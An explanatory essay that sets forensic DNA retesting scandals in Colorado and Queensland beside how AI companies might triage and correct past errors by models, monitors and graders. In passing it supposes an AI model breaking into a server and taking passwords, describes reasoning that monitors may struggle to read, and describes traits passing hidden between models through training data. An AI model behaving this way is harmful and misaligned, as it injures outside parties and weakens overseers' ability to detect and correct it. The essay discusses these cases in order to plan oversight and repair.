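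A retest that confirms the original result may not restore its value in court. In one Colorado murder case, the retest further implicated the defendant, William Jefferson, but the prosecutor thought a trial was too risky after the scandal. Jefferson accepted a 32-year sentence for conspiracy, whereas a murder conviction would have meant life. James Dye, who had been in jail since 2021 awaiting trial for a 1979 killing, pleaded no contest to manslaughter and went free. His lawyer said the retest had contradicted Woods's result, but CBI disputes that claim.

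### Queensland's review of cases from 2007 to 2023

The problem at Queensland's state laboratory was wider because its methods were at fault. A 2022 inquiry found that it had left many DNA samples untested and wrongly called others insufficient. Barton's *Wave of case issues expected in mass DNA retesting* reports that a second inquiry, in 2023, found that an automated method had extracted up to 92% less DNA than the manual one.

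The resulting review covers 41,077 major crime cases from September 2007 to April 2023, according to the laboratory, now called Forensic Science Queensland (2025). The laboratory will retest samples only where a different DNA result could affect a police investigation or court case. Under its *Historical Case Review Principles*, prosecutors make the first decision if a case reached court, and police make it if the case did not. Scientists then decide what further testing, if any, is appropriate. Cases that are before the courts or have someone in custody take priority, and an accused or convicted person can also ask for a review.

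By 29 May 2025, about 9,710 cases had been through the first stage. A quarter of them, 2,431, needed a scientific review, and scientists had completed 1,030 of those.

One estimate allows ten years for the remaining 32,000 or so cases. That is plausible for the first stage, because reviewers had averaged about 4,000 cases a year since the first inquiry reported in December 2022, and at that pace they would clear the rest in about eight years. The scientific stage looks slower. If a quarter of the remaining cases need it, scientists have more than 9,000 still to do, which would take over 20 years at their average pace. Fewer than a quarter may need it, since the most urgent cases went first, and the pace may improve.

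If a review is slow, the evidence it needs can be destroyed before it finishes. Barton reports that Queensland extended the time it can keep existing DNA samples from three years to seven. The Queensland Government (2025) explained that it did not want to destroy suspects' samples before the historical reviews were complete. A ten-year review would need another extension, and each extension reduces the privacy of suspects who are never convicted.

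Retesting uncovered new evidence in 23% (about 100) of an early batch of 445 cases, according to Government Career's *DNA lab re-testing slowly*. New evidence does not necessarily mean the original outcome was wrong, and the batch was probably not a random sample.

The laboratory also has a backlog of new samples, which is a separate queue. The Queensland Government's *New DNA robots delivered as major crime backlog falls* (2026) gives these figures:

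| Waiting for a first test | November 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Major crime samples | 11,703 | 2,240 |
| Samples from theft and other volume crime | 3,679 | 2,151 |

The government also says it has cleared a backlog of 601 rape kits. The announcement gives no figures for progress on the 41,077 historical cases, and the 81% fall in major crime samples does not reflect progress on them.

New samples and historical cases need the same scientists. In May 2025, the Queensland Government (2025) said it would send new samples to outside laboratories so that its own could concentrate on historical cases. It has put the programme's cost at A$50 million over two years.

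Outsourcing also takes staff time. In *Independent Review of Operational Matters at Forensic Science Queensland*, Budowle (2025) supported the new programme but found problems with an earlier one, which used overseas contractors to interpret DNA profiles. The historical review team had to train the contractors, arrange their computer access and check their proficiency, which left less time for its own cases. The contractors then spent most of their time entering and retrieving data in an awkward computer system.

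Budowle also found that the laboratory was again putting speed ahead of quality, partly because it had to carry out the inquiries' recommendations while clearing its backlog. To process rape kits faster, managers approved three new or changed screening procedures before fully verifying them in-house, although their own assessments rated the risk as high. In June 2025, the laboratory halted operations to deal with contamination. Budowle's team could not give the people it criticised a chance to respond, and accepts that some of its facts may be wrong. If its findings are broadly right, the laboratory risked making new errors by rushing to correct past ones.

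### Deciding which cases to check first

Triage means choosing which cases get attention first when there is not enough time for all of them. A sensible ranking depends on how likely each decision is to be wrong, how much harm it does if it is, and how much of that harm someone can still prevent or repair:

value of a check = chance of error × harm if wrong × share still correctable

Dividing this by the time a check takes shows where an hour does the most good. Suppose an AI company has 400 hours to recheck three groups of old decisions, and that each check reliably finds any error:

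| Past decision | Time per check | Chance of error | Harm if wrong | Share still correctable | Value per check | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved chatbot answer | 6 minutes | 10% | $200 | 5% | $1 | $10 |
| Closed alert, server since scrapped | 1 hour | 8% | $100,000 | 1% | $80 | $80 |
| Closed alert, server still in use | 2 hours | 2% | $100,000 | 50% | $1,000 | $500 |

The chatbot answers are the quickest to check and the most likely to be wrong. In 400 hours, staff could check 4,000 of them and find about 400 errors, but prevent only $4,000 of harm. In the same time, they could check 200 alerts for servers still in use, find about four errors, and prevent $200,000 of harm. A manager who judges the re-audit by the number of errors found would wrongly choose the chatbot answers.

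Queensland's rule depends mainly on the harm and whether anyone can still correct it. It accounts for the chance of error through a list of suspect categories, such as samples that the laboratory had called insufficient or processed on one particular machine.

Delay can change which cases should be reviewed first. If a possibly innocent prisoner has six months left to serve, a review a year from now could still clear his name but could not shorten his sentence. A prisoner with 20 years left would lose a year by waiting that long, but would still get most of the benefit. If reviewers can reach both within a year, they should usually start with the prisoner who has six months left.

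Someone has to estimate a case's chance of error before checking it, and Denver's results show how those estimates can go wrong. Checking a random sample of the low-priority cases, as in the mixed design for closed alerts, would show whether the ranking needs to change.

### Remedies for AI errors

An AI company should usually start by notifying outsiders harmed by a past run, because they may still be in danger. If a model broke into a server, the owner needs to know which passwords the model obtained and what it left behind, and the company can try to trace the owner through the server's address. But if a chatbot gave dangerous advice and the company deleted the conversation after 30 days, the company may be unable to identify the user and have to publish a general warning instead.

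Correcting a label takes seconds, but everyone who copied the dataset has to correct their copy too. Published benchmark scores are easier to correct if someone kept each model's answers, as in the word-sense audit, because a program can rescore them against the corrected labels. Otherwise, someone has to rerun every model, which is impossible for those that are no longer available.

Because retraining is expensive, a company should first find out whether the error mattered. After discovering that some graders had seen models' written reasoning during training, OpenAI retrained GPT-5.4 Instant. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI's measure of how much a monitor can learn from the model's reasoning was unaffected. OpenAI did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking, so the evidence for that model is less direct.

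A small trial can also help decide whether to retrain. The experiments on HH-RLHF and the medical dataset suggest that scattered label errors would rarely justify retraining a large model, but systematic errors might.

The cost of retraining also depends on whether the company saved earlier copies of the model. Suppose a training run cost $100 million and the company started using a faulty grader after spending 90% of the money. If it has a copy of the model from just before that point, it can redo the last stage for about $10 million, but otherwise it has to start the whole run again.

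Withdrawing a model prevents further harm at once, but customers lose a model they may have built products on, and the replacement may do their work less well. Withdrawing the model from one task, such as approving code, may be enough. A developer that has published the weights cannot withdraw the model, because anyone who downloaded them can keep running it. If the developer does withdraw a model, it should still keep a copy in the archive.

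The hardest correction is probably tracing the later models that a faulty one helped to train. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones, so a newer model could inherit reasoning that is hard to monitor. Redwood is moderately concerned that developers will struggle to fix such problems in future models, because flawed earlier models contribute so much to their training.

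To trace a fault, a company needs a record of which model wrote, labelled or graded each part of the training data. Suppose a faulty model wrote 2% of its successor's training examples and graded another 30%. A search for text written by the faulty model would miss the 30% that it only graded. If the successor helped to train two more models, the company would have three descendants of the faulty model to examine.

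Deleting the examples that look faulty may not be enough. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned them. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different starting points, but successive models from one company may have the same starting point. The company should therefore inspect the data and test the behavior of each model derived from the faulty one, and retrain only those that show the fault.

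### What can still be corrected after a model is replaced

Replacing a faulty model stops it from making new mistakes but leaves the old ones in place. Code it approved may still be running, and an intruder it missed may still have access. The company can correct both without the old model if it kept a record of what the model approved.

Other effects can't be undone. A student who cited invented articles has already handed in the essay, and a customer who chose a product because of a wrong benchmark score may have signed a long contract. The company can still apologise, explain or pay compensation, but it can't go back and give people the right information before they decide.

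Correcting an old release verdict can mean retesting later models, even after the company has retired the original. Suppose the company gave the next model only a short safety test because it was similar to the first, which had passed a full one. If the first model should have failed, the second was never properly tested. The company should now give the full test to the second model and to any later model whose approval relied on the first model's result.

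### Spending on old errors or on present oversight

There is a strong argument for spending the money on present oversight. A company's current monitor may judge millions of runs in the coming year, and a better one could prevent harm, while many old errors cannot be repaired. Reviewing old decisions can also delay current cases. In Colorado, people who reported sexual assaults in 2024 waited longer because scientists were rereading old files.

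Old errors show where present oversight fails, and the Colorado case also supports this. The Denver Gazette reports that Woods's colleagues raised concerns about her work in 2014 and 2018, and that supervisors mostly played them down. The later review found irregularities in about 9% of her cases. If they were already that common in 2014, a check of 30 random cases would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one irregular case. A reviewer who recognised the irregularity could have stopped her nine years earlier, with a tiny fraction of the work of reviewing 10,800 cases.

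In Queensland, a DNA laboratory began checking almost 1,000 statements from the previous three years after a scientist giving evidence in court noticed a typographical error in a DNA statement. Wuth's *Scandal-hit DNA laboratory audits hundreds of cases* reports that 10% to 15% of the first 300 contained mistakes such as wrong case numbers or dates. Those 300 were enough to show that the laboratory's proofreading was poor. Checking the rest would reveal little more about the proofreading, but could still matter a great deal to the people in those cases.

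A small sample of past decisions is often enough to learn what caused the errors, but correcting them all can require searching the whole archive. Suppose a company's monitor misses 20 incidents a year, each costing $50,000. The company could spend $100,000 on reviewers who would catch three more incidents, saving $150,000, or on rechecking a sample of old alerts and fixing any common cause it finds. If a fix would prevent ten incidents in the next year, saving $500,000, the re-audit is the better choice as long as the chance of finding such a cause is above 30%.

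That chance is much higher if the company still uses the same monitor, instructions or training data. If it has replaced all of them, it may learn little from old errors. The choice is also easier when the same tool can check both past and new training runs, as OpenAI's detector for graded reasoning can.

A wrongly convicted prisoner or a company whose passwords were stolen deserves help even if the institution learns nothing from the case, so repairs should be justified separately from learning. The budget for repairs should also pay for staff to cover current work. Colorado had $7.4 million for its old cases but still ran short of scientists for new ones.
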